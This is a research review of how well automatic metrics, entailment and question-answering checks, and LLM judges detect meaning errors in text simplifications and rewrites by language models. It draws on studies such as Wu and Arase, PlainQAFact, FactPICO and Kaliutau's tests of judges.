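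A model trained on matched Wikipedia and Simple Wikipedia articles measures how similar each sentence of the original is to each sentence of the rewrite and of the reference. The method links two sentences if their similarity is above 0.5, and all sentences connected by links form a group. For example, if a rewrite splits the stroke sentence into one about the drug and one about older patients, both link to the original sentence, and the metric scores them together. The final score is the average of the group scores. The version that uses LENS as the metric is called Agg-LENS.

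They tested it on three collections. In the first, people had compared 120 pairs of simplified medical abstracts, written by GPT-4 and four versions of the older model BART. LENS put 83 pairs in the right order and Agg-LENS 86, which raised the coefficient from 0.383 to 0.433. The gain was larger on the news paragraphs from Agrawal and Carpuat's comprehension test, where the correlation with correct answers rose from 0.196 to 0.360. BERTScore did as well without any grouping (0.365).

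On the third collection, which consists of Wikipedia paragraphs, Agg-LENS had a correlation of 0.506 with simplicity but −0.003 with meaning preservation. Maddela and Alva-Manchego recommend Agg-LENS for readability and fluency, and the grouped version of BERTScore for meaning. When there is no reference, they recommend REFeREE, grouped for meaning and ungrouped for everything else.

They then checked whether specific errors lower the metrics' scores. They took 60 simplifications by ChatGPT, damaged each one in six ways, and counted how often a metric scored the damaged version lower, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

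| Damage | LENS | Agg-LENS | REFeREE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the longest fifth of the sentences | 60% | 82% | 11% | 83% |
| Add two sentences from the same article | 53% | 68% | 98% | 97% |
| Add two sentences from another article | 88% | 80% | 99% | 100% |
| Scramble some words in a fifth of the sentences | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Change the order of a fifth of the sentences | 73% | 82% | 84% | 90% |
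| Replace with the original, lightly paraphrased | 83% | 47% | 92% | 16% |

Every metric in the table detected scrambled words each time, but each did badly on another kind of flaw. LENS barely detected extra sentences on the same topic. REFeREE scored the shortened version higher in nearly nine out of ten cases, perhaps because deleting the longest sentences makes a text look simpler. BERTScore scored a near-copy of the original higher than the real simplification. Grouping removed the worst of REFeREE's problem with deletions (76%) but made Agg-LENS worse at detecting near-copies.

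These are also large errors. No test changes a single word such as "may", and such a change is harder to detect than added or deleted sentences.

### Errors in the output of four models

*An In-depth Evaluation of Large Language Models in Sentence Simplification* (Wu and Arase, 2024) is the most direct test of trained metrics on LLM output. The 2025 version covers GPT-4, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.2-3B and Control-T5, an older system trained specifically for simplification.

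Seven advanced learners of English checked 4,500 simplifications for seven types of error, such as harder words, changed meaning and needless repetition. The source sentences came from Wikipedia, Newsela and, for the LLMs only, public administration documents. The labellers discussed their labels in 20 sessions of about three hours each until they agreed on every one. They found errors in 15% of Qwen's outputs, 20% of GPT-4's, 28% of Llama's and 35% of Control-T5's.

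GPT-4's most common error was replacing words with harder ones. For instance, in a sentence about a performer in Saudi Arabia, it changed "the only female entertainer allowed to perform" to "the sole woman performer permitted". Other errors changed the facts. In one original sentence, the football club Gimnasia hired a famous Colombian trainer, Francisco Maturana, and then Julio César Falcioni. In the simplification, both men are famous Colombian trainers.

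Neither LENS nor BERTScore detected such errors reliably. The correlation between the presence of an error and the score was −0.16 for LENS and −0.12 for BERTScore, where −1 would mean perfect separation. For GPT-4 alone, the values were −0.10 and −0.12.

In a second task, three people rated a larger set of 10,471 outputs from 1 to 3 on fluency, meaning preservation and simplicity. Wu and Arase call an output good if at least two of the three gave it top marks on every quality, and poor otherwise. Of the 2,892 outputs from each LLM, 299 of GPT-4's, 309 of Qwen's and 1,312 of Llama's were poor, as were 1,244 of Control-T5's 1,795. The table shows how each metric correlates with an output being good overall and with it being good on a single quality.

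| Model | LENS, overall | LENS, meaning | LENS, simplicity | BERTScore, overall | BERTScore, meaning | BERTScore, simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Control-T5 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.19 |

Both metrics matched people's judgments best for the older system and worst for GPT-4. If the scores of good and poor outputs follow bell curves of equal width, we can convert each coefficient into the chance that a random good output scores higher than a random poor one. A coefficient of 0.60 corresponds to 86%, 0.34 to 70%, 0.20 to 61% and 0.01 to about 50%.

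### How much the near-zero figures prove

The rarity of poor outputs could be enough to produce low correlations. A metric with a correlation of 0.34 when good and poor outputs are equally common will get only about 0.22 when a tenth of the outputs are poor. To avoid this, Wu and Arase discarded good outputs at random until the two groups were the same size. For GPT-4 this left 299 of each, and LENS had a correlation of 0.01. With a sample of that size, the true value is probably between −0.07 and 0.09, so imbalance doesn't explain the low correlation and a strong relation is unlikely.

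Control-T5's values in the simplicity columns mean little because only 27 of its outputs were poor in simplicity. The results also depend on Newsela, whose simplifications often delete a great deal. Without Newsela, BERTScore's overall correlation fell from 0.20 to −0.07 for GPT-4 and from 0.60 to 0.37 for Control-T5, so much of its apparent ability was in detecting lost content.

Balancing the groups does not restore the range of quality. A poor sentence by Control-T5 may have lost half its content, while a poor one by GPT-4 may differ from a good one by a single word. Outputs with errors nearly always had only one type of error, which usually occurred once. The word "sole" can hardly change a score for the whole sentence much, but the error label counts it the same as a false claim.

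LENS's overall 0.01 also combines different results. Its scores were somewhat related to the simplicity of GPT-4's outputs but not to their meaning. Of the poor outputs, 168 fell short on meaning and 135 on simplicity, so a score that reflects only simplicity misses most of the problems.

The 0.01 is compatible with the 0.331 that LENS reached on SimpEval2022, because the two tests differ. SimpEval2022 tested whether a metric could pick the better of two simplifications of the same sentence, often with one from a much weaker system. Wu and Arase pooled one model's outputs for hundreds of different sentences, and some originals may lead to higher scores than others, however well the model simplifies them. LENS may therefore still help to choose between a good and a weak simplifier, but it gives almost no help in finding the faulty sentences in GPT-4's output.

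### Ranking whole systems

Wu and Arase also checked whether SARI, BLEU and Flesch-Kincaid rank the four systems as people do. People preferred GPT-4 and Qwen, mainly because these systems kept more of the meaning. The table shows the results on two of the four collections, with SARI and BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | SARI, ASSET | BLEU, ASSET | Grade, ASSET | SARI, Newsela | BLEU, Newsela | Grade, Newsela |
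|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.3 | 59.3 | 7.6 | 41.4 | 13.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.9 | 69.8 | 8.2 | 41.7 | 17.0 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.5 | 67.8 | 8.2 | 41.9 | 13.9 | 4.1 |
| Control-T5 | 44.9 | 74.5 | 6.3 | 38.6 | 24.0 | 4.2 |

Control-T5 had the highest BLEU score on both collections, although people rated its meaning preservation on Newsela at only 1.16 out of 3. It also had a lower Flesch-Kincaid grade level than GPT-4 and Qwen on every collection they shared, and people also found its sentences simple.

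SARI came closest to the human ranking, and Wu and Arase consider it the best of the three metrics, but it also made mistakes. On Newsela it ranked Llama slightly ahead, although Llama sometimes ran several simplifications together, in one case saying three times that a landowner would not sell. On a fourth set of references for Wikipedia sentences, it ranked Control-T5 first.

SARI also had an advantage in this comparison because Wu and Arase used it to choose the prompts. They tried 15 prompts for GPT-4, kept the one with the highest SARI for each collection, and reused it for the other LLMs. The choice of prompt changed SARI by 3.6 to 8.3 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and Control-T5 on either collection in the table. With another prompt, the systems' SARI ranking might have been different.

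### Later tests

Later studies have not found a trained metric that clearly solves the problem. *AutoMetrics* tried 48 existing metrics on SimpEval, and the one it selected using a separate part of the data had a Kendall correlation of 0.246 with human ratings. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B, used as judges with the raters' own instructions, reached 0.272 and 0.294, and a weighted combination of existing metrics and LLM judges reached about 0.32. A language model trained directly on the available ratings reached only 0.076, which fits Huang and Kochmar's finding that a metric needs far more training data than people can rate. One way around the shortage is to replace the human raters with LLMs, as in *DETECT*, which adapts the design of LENS to German and is trained on LLM scores.

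*Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared five LLMs. Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.3 did best. Flesch-Kincaid, BERTScore and a version of SARI for long texts were useful for broad comparisons between the models, but agreed only partly with human judgments.

These models are one or more generations old. The trend from Control-T5 to GPT-4 suggests that the metrics would be even worse at detecting a newer model's faulty sentences, if its errors are rarer and smaller.

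Explanations that a model adds to a text pose another difficulty. Maddela and Alva-Manchego left them out of their study, so their results for Agg-LENS do not cover a rewrite that defines a medical term. *A Meta-evaluation of Automatic Metrics for Elaborative Simplification* (2026) collected human ratings of how well LLM-written explanations fit the text and how informative they were. Small LLM judges agreed poorly with these ratings, but larger ones with structured prompts agreed better. The human raters agreed with each other less on informativeness than on fit.

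## Do entailment and question-answering checks catch unfaithful rewrites?

Entailment checks test whether one text follows from another, so they are better suited than similarity scores to finding a rewrite that claims more than its original. But their scores often depend on wording too, and they reject true explanations added for lay readers. Checks that generate and answer questions have similar problems. Both kinds of check can work without a reference, but much of the evidence on them comes from summaries, which cut far more than most rewrites do.

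### Similar texts that do not follow from each other

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither, which is called neutral.

Two texts can have almost the same embedding even when neither follows from the other. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions with an LLM's summary of people's replies to each question. The average cosine similarity was above 99% for every model, but an entailment model classified only 3.4 to 9.0% of the answers as following from the summary. It classified 4.3 to 6.9% as contradicting the summary and the rest as neutral.

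These texts answered open questions rather than rewriting human replies. A good answer need not follow from what other people said, so the low entailment rates don't show that the answers were bad. But the rates cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that the high cosines indicate preserved meaning. When asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, one model named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which the summary of human replies did not mention, yet the cosine was 99.52%. A bare list of office words, answering a question about vocabulary at work, got 97.95%. This embedding model would probably give almost any two texts on the same topic similarly high scores.

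### Scoring one sentence at a time

Entailment models work best on short texts, so metrics such as SummaC split the texts into sentences. The simplest version has three steps.

1. For each sentence of the rewrite, estimate the probability that each sentence of the original entails it.
2. Keep the highest of these probabilities.
3. Average the results over all sentences of the rewrite.

A second version of SummaC replaces this fixed rule with a small trained layer. AlignScore also averages the highest values, but it compares each sentence with longer chunks of the original. Its model was trained on question-answering and summarisation data as well as entailment data.

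Suppose the original says "The drug may reduce the risk of stroke in some older patients. It can cause dizziness." The rewrite says "The medicine will make a stroke less likely in all older people. It can make you dizzy." The table gives invented probabilities that each row's sentence entails each column's sentence.

| | Rewrite, sentence 1 | Rewrite, sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, sentence 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
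| Original, sentence 2 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The highest values are 0.10 and 0.95, so the score, their average, is 0.53. A reader can see from the low value that the first sentence needs checking. The average is less helpful in a long text. If one sentence in a 12-sentence leaflet scores 0.10 and the others score 0.95, the leaflet scores 0.88. A researcher looking for single errors should therefore report the lowest sentence score as well as the average.

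Taking the highest value also assumes that one place in the original supports each sentence of the rewrite. If a sentence combines facts from two distant sentences in the original, neither one entails it by itself, so it gets a low score even if it is faithful.

### Which text has to entail which

SummaC and AlignScore test whether the original entails the rewrite. Testing the opposite direction, whether the rewrite entails the original, gives different results. That test would pass the unfaithful stroke sentence, because the sentence entails the original. The table shows what a perfect entailment model would find for the two-sentence original above.

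| Change in the rewrite | Original entails rewrite | Rewrite entails original |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning | yes | yes |
| "Will" and "all" replace "may" and "some" | no | yes |
| The sentence on dizziness is missing | yes | no |
| "May affect the risk" replaces "may reduce the risk" | yes | no |
| "Younger" replaces "older" | no | no |
| A true sentence explains what a stroke is | no | yes |

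Testing whether the original entails the rewrite detects additions and overstatements, while testing the reverse detects omissions and vagueness. A paraphrase should pass both tests, but a simplification may reasonably fail the second, because leaving out details is a normal way to make a text easier. Entailment tests can't determine which omissions matter, so someone must judge that separately.

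The direction of an entailment test also matters for words that express how sure a writer is, such as "might" and "likely". Belem and colleagues, who call these words *epistemic markers*, cite studies showing that press releases, news stories and social media posts about science often fail to preserve them, so the problem is older than LLMs. Replacing "may" with "will" should fail a test of whether the original entails the rewrite, but replacing "will" with "may" should pass it. Most of the models Belem and colleagues tested raised certainty more often than they lowered it, so this usual direction suits the more common error. Catching a rewrite that turns a firm warning into a possible one requires testing whether the rewrite entails the original.

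### Errors in simplified sentences

These predictions assume a perfect entailment model. Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, compared real metrics with human labels. They sorted errors into three types:

- An *insertion* adds information that the original lacks.
- A *deletion* leaves information out.
- A *substitution* changes information. For example, "100 cats and 200 dogs" becomes "200 cats and 200 dogs".

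Three crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test labelled each sentence for each error type. They used 0 for no change or a trivial one, 1 for a change that kept the main idea, 2 for a change that lost it, and a separate label for gibberish. The workers saw simplifications from two collections, one from Wikipedia and the other from Newsela's simplest reading level, and the output of five systems that predate current LLMs. The table shows the share of sentences labelled 1 or 2.

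| Simplifications | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela, by editors | 31.3% | 83.7% | 4.6% |
| Newsela, by T5 | 16.6% | 70.6% | 5.9% |
| Wikipedia, by people | 6.6% | 21.5% | 7.6% |
| Wikipedia, by T5 | 2.4% | 17.6% | 1.6% |
| Wikipedia, by ACCESS | 9.1% | 40.6% | 26.8% |

Some changes in the table are not mistakes. Newsela's editors rewrote whole articles, so a fact missing from one sentence may appear in the next. A checker that compares single sentences would therefore reject many professional rewrites. Other changes were serious. One original said that Mary Barra's appointment at General Motors made her the first female head of a major car company, but a system wrote "just one woman leads a major automobile company."

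Devaraj and colleagues then correlated several scores with the severity of each error type in the systems' output. In the table, a positive value means the score gets worse as errors become more severe.

| Score | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words in common | 0.385 | 0.695 | 0.101 |
| BERTScore | 0.400 | 0.748 | 0.125 |
| FactCC | 0.311 | 0.418 | 0.165 |
| DAE | 0.109 | 0.217 | 0.277 |

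SARI's correlations were positive for some systems and collections and negative for others. The similarity scores detected deletions well but barely detected substitutions, and simple word overlap did nearly as well as BERTScore.

FactCC and DAE test whether the original supports the simplification, so insertions should change their scores and most deletions should not. But both correlated more strongly with deletions than with insertions. A likely reason is that severe deletions came with larger changes to the text, and Durmus and colleagues had found that these two metrics give higher scores to copied passages in summaries.

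DAE detected substitutions best, but its score of 0.277 is still low. The labels may be part of the reason. Workers labelling the human-written simplifications agreed much less on substitutions (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.200) than on deletions (0.639), and severe substitutions were rare. Devaraj and colleagues also trained RoBERTa models to detect the errors, but had only 33 examples of severe substitutions to train on. The models' F1 scores for severe errors, out of 100, were 52.1 for deletions, 30.4 for insertions and 9.5 for substitutions. Changing "may" to "will" would count as a substitution, which every method detected poorly.

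### Checking with generated questions

A question-based metric works much like Agrawal and Carpuat's test of readers, except that a program writes and answers the questions. When the program writes questions from the rewrite and answers them from the original, a wrong or missing answer points to an addition or a distortion. When it writes them from the original and answers them from the rewrite, a wrong or missing answer points to an omission. QuestEval uses both kinds of question.

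PlainQAFact, a metric for medical summaries in plain language, takes its questions from the rewrite (You and Guo, 2025).

1. A trained classifier labels each sentence of the summary as a simplification of the source or as an added explanation.
2. An LLM picks key phrases from the sentence, which serve as the expected answers.
3. A second model writes a question for each phrase, and a third removes questions that the summary itself cannot answer.
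4. Another model answers the remaining questions. For a simplification it searches the scientific abstract, and for an explanation it also searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.
5. BERTScore compares these answers with the expected ones.

The final score weights the two types of sentence by their number:

score = (s × n_s + e × n_e) / (n_s + n_e)

Here s and e are the average scores of the simplified and explanatory sentences, and n_s and n_e are the number of each. Six simplified sentences averaging 0.8 and four explanatory sentences averaging 0.5 give (4.8 + 2.0) / 10 = 0.68.

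Like the test with human readers, a question-based check misses any error that no question covers. Even a question about who benefits might not expose the unfaithful stroke sentence. The expected answer would be "all older patients" and the answer in the original would be "some older patients", but BERTScore would probably rate these phrases as very similar.

You and Guo found an error that PlainQAFact, a question-answering check, missed. An LLM's summary gave a range of specificity values for physicians as "0.86-0.97 and 0", where the zero was a mistake. The check's question was whose performance the range described, and the answer was "physicians" in both the summary and the source. You and Guo warn that PlainQAFact may overlook wrong numbers. True sentences can also fail the check. One summary said that patients recover from an "infection", but the answer found in the source was "SARS-CoV-2",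 and the comparison did not treat the two as the same.

### True explanations that the original does not contain

A writer who explains a medical term for lay readers has to add information. PlainFact, a collection by You and Guo, has 200 plain-language summaries of medical reviews, written by the review authors. Annotators with biomedical degrees labelled 44% of the 2,740 sentences as explanations, and about two-thirds of these had no matching sentence in the scientific abstract. A perfect entailment check against the abstract would therefore reject at least 29% of the sentences, although the researchers assume that every sentence is true. The annotators agreed only moderately on which sentences were explanations (kappa 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement), so these shares are approximate.

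A check that ignored all additions would stop penalizing true ones but would also miss false ones. PlainQAFact searches outside reference works to distinguish them. On summaries made up only of explanations, its AUC was 0.727 when it searched the abstract alone and 0.810 when it also searched the reference works. But searching creates new errors. One summary correctly describes a contraceptive patch as a "small, thin, adhesive square". PlainQAFact found a passage about wound care, answered "nonstick dressing" and gave the sentence a low score.

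The next table compares several metrics by AUC, which is how often a metric scores a true summary higher than a false one. GPT-4o wrote the false versions of the PlainFact summaries, following instructions from You and Guo to make each sentence incorrect. In FareBio, seven LLMs summarized 25 biomedical articles, and the errors are ones the LLMs made themselves.

| Metric | PlainFact | FareBio |
|---|---|---|
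| PlainQAFact | 0.964 | 0.661 |
| QAFactEval (questions) | 0.964 | 0.816 |
| AlignScore | 0.925 | 0.810 |
| SummaC | 0.741 | 0.825 |
| QuestEval | 0.701 | 0.864 |
| DAE | 0.517 | 0.534 |

The PlainFact test is fairly easy because every sentence of a false summary is wrong, whereas a typical LLM rewrite has perhaps one wrong sentence among many correct ones. FareBio does not test such mixed summaries either, because You and Guo put the sentences marked true and those marked false into separate summaries. On FareBio, PlainQAFact did worse than every other metric in the table except DAE. But these results do not show which metric is best, because FareBio gave only 33 false summaries, so PlainQAFact's true AUC could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.82. You and Guo also found sentences that annotators had marked false although the source clearly supports them.

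*APPLS*, an earlier test set for metrics of plain-language summaries, uses rules to damage human-written summaries. According to You and Guo, one rule replaces a term, such as the name of a disease or virus, with a related one from a medical database so that the new sentence contradicts the old one but remains fluent. They report that *APPLS* found that common metrics can check content that the source supports but not added information. They object that changes made by rules may produce implausible text, but when they repeated their own test with this kind of swap, PlainQAFact again did better than the other automatic metrics.

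### Medical summaries by LLMs

*FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains expert ratings of the errors that LLMs make on their own. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca, a small model based on an earlier Llama, each wrote plain-language summaries of 115 clinical trial abstracts, 345 summaries in all. Two fifth-year medical students rated from 1 to 4 how accurately each summary described the patients, treatment, comparison group, outcomes and findings. They also marked added information and judged whether it was correct.

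Many additions were correct and useful, such as calling third molars "wisdom teeth". Others stated a research question as fact. One study aimed to find out whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats, and Llama 2 wrote that it "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones". GPT-4 suggested morphine injections for "granny or grandpa", which a rater rejected as bad advice although the information was technically true. An entailment check or a textbook search might not catch this kind of error.

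The table compares the ratings with the metrics' average scores for each model. Each metric has its own scale.

| Measure | Alpaca | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' average rating (1–4) | 3.53 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Summaries with a false addition | 7.0% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Word overlap with the abstract (ROUGE-L) | 0.479 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| QAFactEval | 3.680 | 1.976 | 1.894 |
| QuestEval | 0.547 | 0.415 | 0.412 |
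| AlignScore | 0.884 | 0.683 | 0.610 |
| DAE | 0.654 | 0.317 | 0.379 |

Alpaca got the best ratings mostly by copying, and its summaries were no easier to read than the abstracts by Flesch-Kincaid grade. Every metric ranked it first by a wide margin. QAFactEval and QuestEval scored GPT-4 and Llama 2 almost the same, although the experts saw a bigger gap between those two than between Alpaca and GPT-4. The metrics may give higher scores to copied wording. Their scores may instead reflect false additions, which follow a similar pattern and which the experts' ratings of the trial details did not count. The averages can't show which explanation is right.

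For individual summaries, the rank correlation with the experts' average rating was 0.412 for QuestEval, 0.406 for QAFactEval, 0.348 for AlignScore and 0.219 for DAE. GPT-4 reached 0.619 with instructions that Joseph and colleagues based on the experts' questions. The dedicated metrics might do worse at comparing summaries from a single model, because large differences in copying between models would no longer help them.

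Omissions also lowered the ratings. In one trial, some people received general advice on healthy eating and others received personal advice, in one case based on a gene test. GPT-4's summary left out the general advice, so a reader could not tell what the researchers compared. An entailment check in the usual direction, from abstract to summary, would not penalise this omission, because the remaining statements may all follow from the abstract.

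### Scores that change when the meaning does not

A good check should give the same score to two versions that say the same thing. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested this on summaries of science fiction stories, European court judgments and computer science papers. They had GPT-4o edit each summary in seven ways. For six, it was told to keep the facts, and for the seventh, it inserted an unrelated sentence from the source. They then found the source passages most similar to each summary sentence, used a metric to score the sentence against each passage and kept the highest score.

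The table shows average scores for the 351 court summaries. MiniCheck and UniEval are trained models that judge directly whether a source supports a text. The SummaC scores come from the version that uses the simple rule.

| Metric | Unedited | Paraphrased | Simplified | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
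| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

AlignScore fell by 0.14 when GPT-4o paraphrased the summaries and rose when it inserted an irrelevant sentence from the source. Someone choosing between versions by AlignScore would tend to pick the padded one over the paraphrase. MiniCheck and UniEval scores changed much less.

The same score can also mean different things for different kinds of text. AlignScore averaged 0.52 on the unedited court summaries and 0.18 on the story summaries, although people wrote both. Including more of the source around each passage raised the average for the court summaries from 0.36 to 0.64. In such long documents, a low score may mean only that the evidence is scattered. Most rewrites stay closer to their originals, so the problem should be smaller for an edited email than for a summary of a novel.

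The results for negated summaries are harder to interpret because many of the negated sentences seem to be false. GPT-4o was asked to add negations without changing the meaning, as in "not inexpensive" for "expensive", and Mujahid and colleagues count the large drops in MiniCheck and UniEval scores as a weakness in handling logical negation. But one summary said that certain neural networks learn from observations of how fluids move, and the edited version says that they do not. When the researchers used an entailment model to compare the edited sentences with the unedited summaries, it marked 54 to 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit.

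Mujahid and colleagues argue that a sentence may look contradictory on its own even though the whole summary keeps its meaning. That can't explain the sentence about neural networks, and nobody checked the edited summaries by hand, so the lower MiniCheck and UniEval scores may have been correct. On the story summaries, the AlignScore result rose from 0.18 to 0.20 after the negations. AlignScore may therefore have failed to detect reversed claims there, although its scores changed sharply for harmless paraphrases of court summaries.

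## Can a language model judge whether a rewrite keeps the meaning?

An LLM judge can tell a faithful rewrite from a badly wrong one, and in such cases it agrees with human judgments better than similarity scores do. It is much less reliable when a rewrite changes one important word and rewords the rest without changing its meaning.

### How a judge is set up

The judge's prompt contains the original, the rewrite and instructions on what to look for. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, told judges to assess whether each rewrite preserves the meaning of the original, and not to check the original against outside knowledge. Under this instruction, a rewrite that corrects a false claim in the original is unfaithful, even though it is more accurate.

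The model can answer yes or no, or give a score. Some researchers have the model write the score, while others calculate it from the model's probabilities. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) multiplies each score from 1 to 5 by the probability the model assigns to it, then adds the results. For example, probabilities of 0.1 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5 give a score of 4.2.

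A *rubric* describes what each score means, and a poor one leaves some rewrites without a suitable score. *AutoMetrics* gives its judges the instructions that human raters of simplifications had used, which combine simplicity, fluency and meaning in one scale. A score of 75 means the rewrite is somewhat simpler, mostly fluent and close in meaning, while 25 means it is no simpler and loses the meaning. Neither score fits "Old people who take this drug won't have a stroke", which is simple and fluent but wrong.

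*DETECT* avoids this problem by having the judge score each quality separately from 0 to 100. It then combines the scores:

total = 0.4 × meaning + 0.4 × simplicity + 0.2 × fluency

If the score for meaning, simplicity or fluency is below 25, the total is the lowest of the three. A rewrite that scores 10, 90 and 100 therefore gets 10 instead of 60.

In principle, a language model judge can treat one changed "may" as more serious than ten harmless synonyms, which similarity scores cannot do. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) found some sign of this in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*. They asked seven LLMs to score the similarity of two texts that differed in one sentence. Every model took off more points for an inserted "not" than for a changed name or a swap between "and" and "or". When each text was a single sentence, the average score for a sentence and its negation ranged from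 18 to 52 out of 100, depending on the model. Embedding models often give such pairs a cosine similarity above 0.9.

### Agreement on clear errors

Six models wrote the 360 simplifications of German news sentences in the test data for *DETECT*. Three experts and three small LLMs (7 or 8 billion parameters) rated them, and the researchers averaged the LLMs' scores. The table shows how each score correlates with the experts' average ratings.

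| Score | Meaning preservation | Simplicity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| BERTScore | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| BLEU | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| SARI | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The language-model judges assessed meaning far better than the older metrics did. But the test included many serious failures, which favors any metric that can detect them. The experts gave a third of the rewrites the top mark for meaning and a smaller cluster a mark near 0. The judges still gave total scores between 40 and 100 to a distinct group of rewrites that the experts scored below 20 in total.

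Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BIOME-Bench*, tested a judge on planted errors. They took explanations of how molecules interact in a biological process and made two versions of each, a faithful rewording and a fluent version with the wrong molecules or the wrong relations between them. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, then scored both versions against the original from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Faithful rewording | Planted errors |
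|---|---|---|
| Covers the biological outcome | 4.66 | 3.44 |
| Causal reasoning | 4.92 | 3.17 |
| Factual accuracy | 5.00 | 2.21 |
| No invented content | 5.00 | 2.48 |
| Average | 4.89 | 2.82 |

The judge hardly lowered its scores for new wording, which is where similarity scores fail. But the planted errors were in the main content of each explanation, so they were hard to miss. The averages also don't show how many of the wrong versions still got a 4 or a 5.

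### The same error in new surroundings

Kaliutau tested smaller errors. He took 80 English passages of 47 to 262 words from a collection of LLM-written texts and changed one word or phrase in each. Forty changes were to modality, such as possibility becoming certainty. Another 29 were to frequency or quantity, such as "some streams" becoming "all streams", and 11 were to precision, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". Each altered passage went to the judges in three conditions:

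- *Bare edit*: the passage differs from the original only in the planted change.
- *Rewrite*: Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, reworded every other sentence but copied the altered one word for word. Its instructions were to keep all the other claims.
- *Checklist*: the passages are the same rewrites, but the judge's prompt also lists what to check, including qualifications, negation, possibility versus necessity, frequency, scope and causal claims. It adds that a change in certainty makes a text unacceptable even if the gist is the same.

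In every call, the judge saw the original and three candidates in random order: the altered passage, a harmless version that differed only in a heading, and a version that contradicted the original. The judge should always have rejected the altered passage, so every approval of it is a *false approval*. The table shows the number of false approvals among the valid responses.

| Judge | Bare edit | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
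|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 |

Kaliutau then compared pairs of conditions, using only the passages with a valid verdict in both. Rewriting the surroundings raised the rate of false approval by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. The checklist lowered it by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM. No passage's verdict changed in the opposite direction in either comparison.

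Because 36 of the 960 planned responses were missing or invalid, five of the eight comparisons fell short of the completeness that Kaliutau had required in advance. Every effect would keep the same direction even if all the missing verdicts had gone against it.

One passage begins "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". When only "often" was changed to "always", DeepSeek rejected the rewrite because the new word altered the claim. When the rest of the passage was reworded too, DeepSeek approved it and described the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite and cited the change in frequency.

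In that case the model's explanation named the error, so the problem was the standard it applied. Usually the explanation did not name the error. It contained both the old and the new word in 13 of Qwen's 27 false approvals of rewrites, 5 of GLM's 18, 8 of DeepSeek's 60 and none of Gemma's 61. This count is rough, because an explanation can mention the words for another reason or describe the change without them. It suggests that the checklist may help both by telling the model which changes count and by prompting it to look for them.

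### How far the result reaches

Gemma's rewrites changed more than they should have. A reviewer who did not know the verdicts checked 24 of them and found a possible further change of meaning in 20. In one, a tentative inference had become definite. The judges therefore had more reasons to reject the rewrites than the bare edits, yet they approved more of the rewrites. The extra changes also make the checklist's effect harder to interpret, because a judge may have rejected a passage for an extra change and missed the planted one. In the "often" case, DeepSeek's explanation mentioned both.

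In 2 of the 24 rewrites, the planted change was no longer clear in its new context. In one, the next sentence gave an explicit exception to the added "always", so approving such a passage isn't obviously a mistake.

One annotator selected all the changes, and nobody asked a group of readers whether they would reject them. Some readers might take "always" in the sentence about familiarity as a figure of speech, but few would accept "exactly" for "roughly" in a measurement. The passages were chosen because they contained a phrase suitable for a clear change, so the percentages don't estimate how often a judge approves unfaithful rewrites in ordinary use. The results might also differ with another rewriting model.

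The most important gap is that Kaliutau did not test whether the checklist makes judges reject faithful paraphrases. The harmless control changed only a heading, so a judge that rejected every reworded text would have got a perfect result in the checklist condition. One small warning sign is that GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of 77 passages that differed only in the heading.

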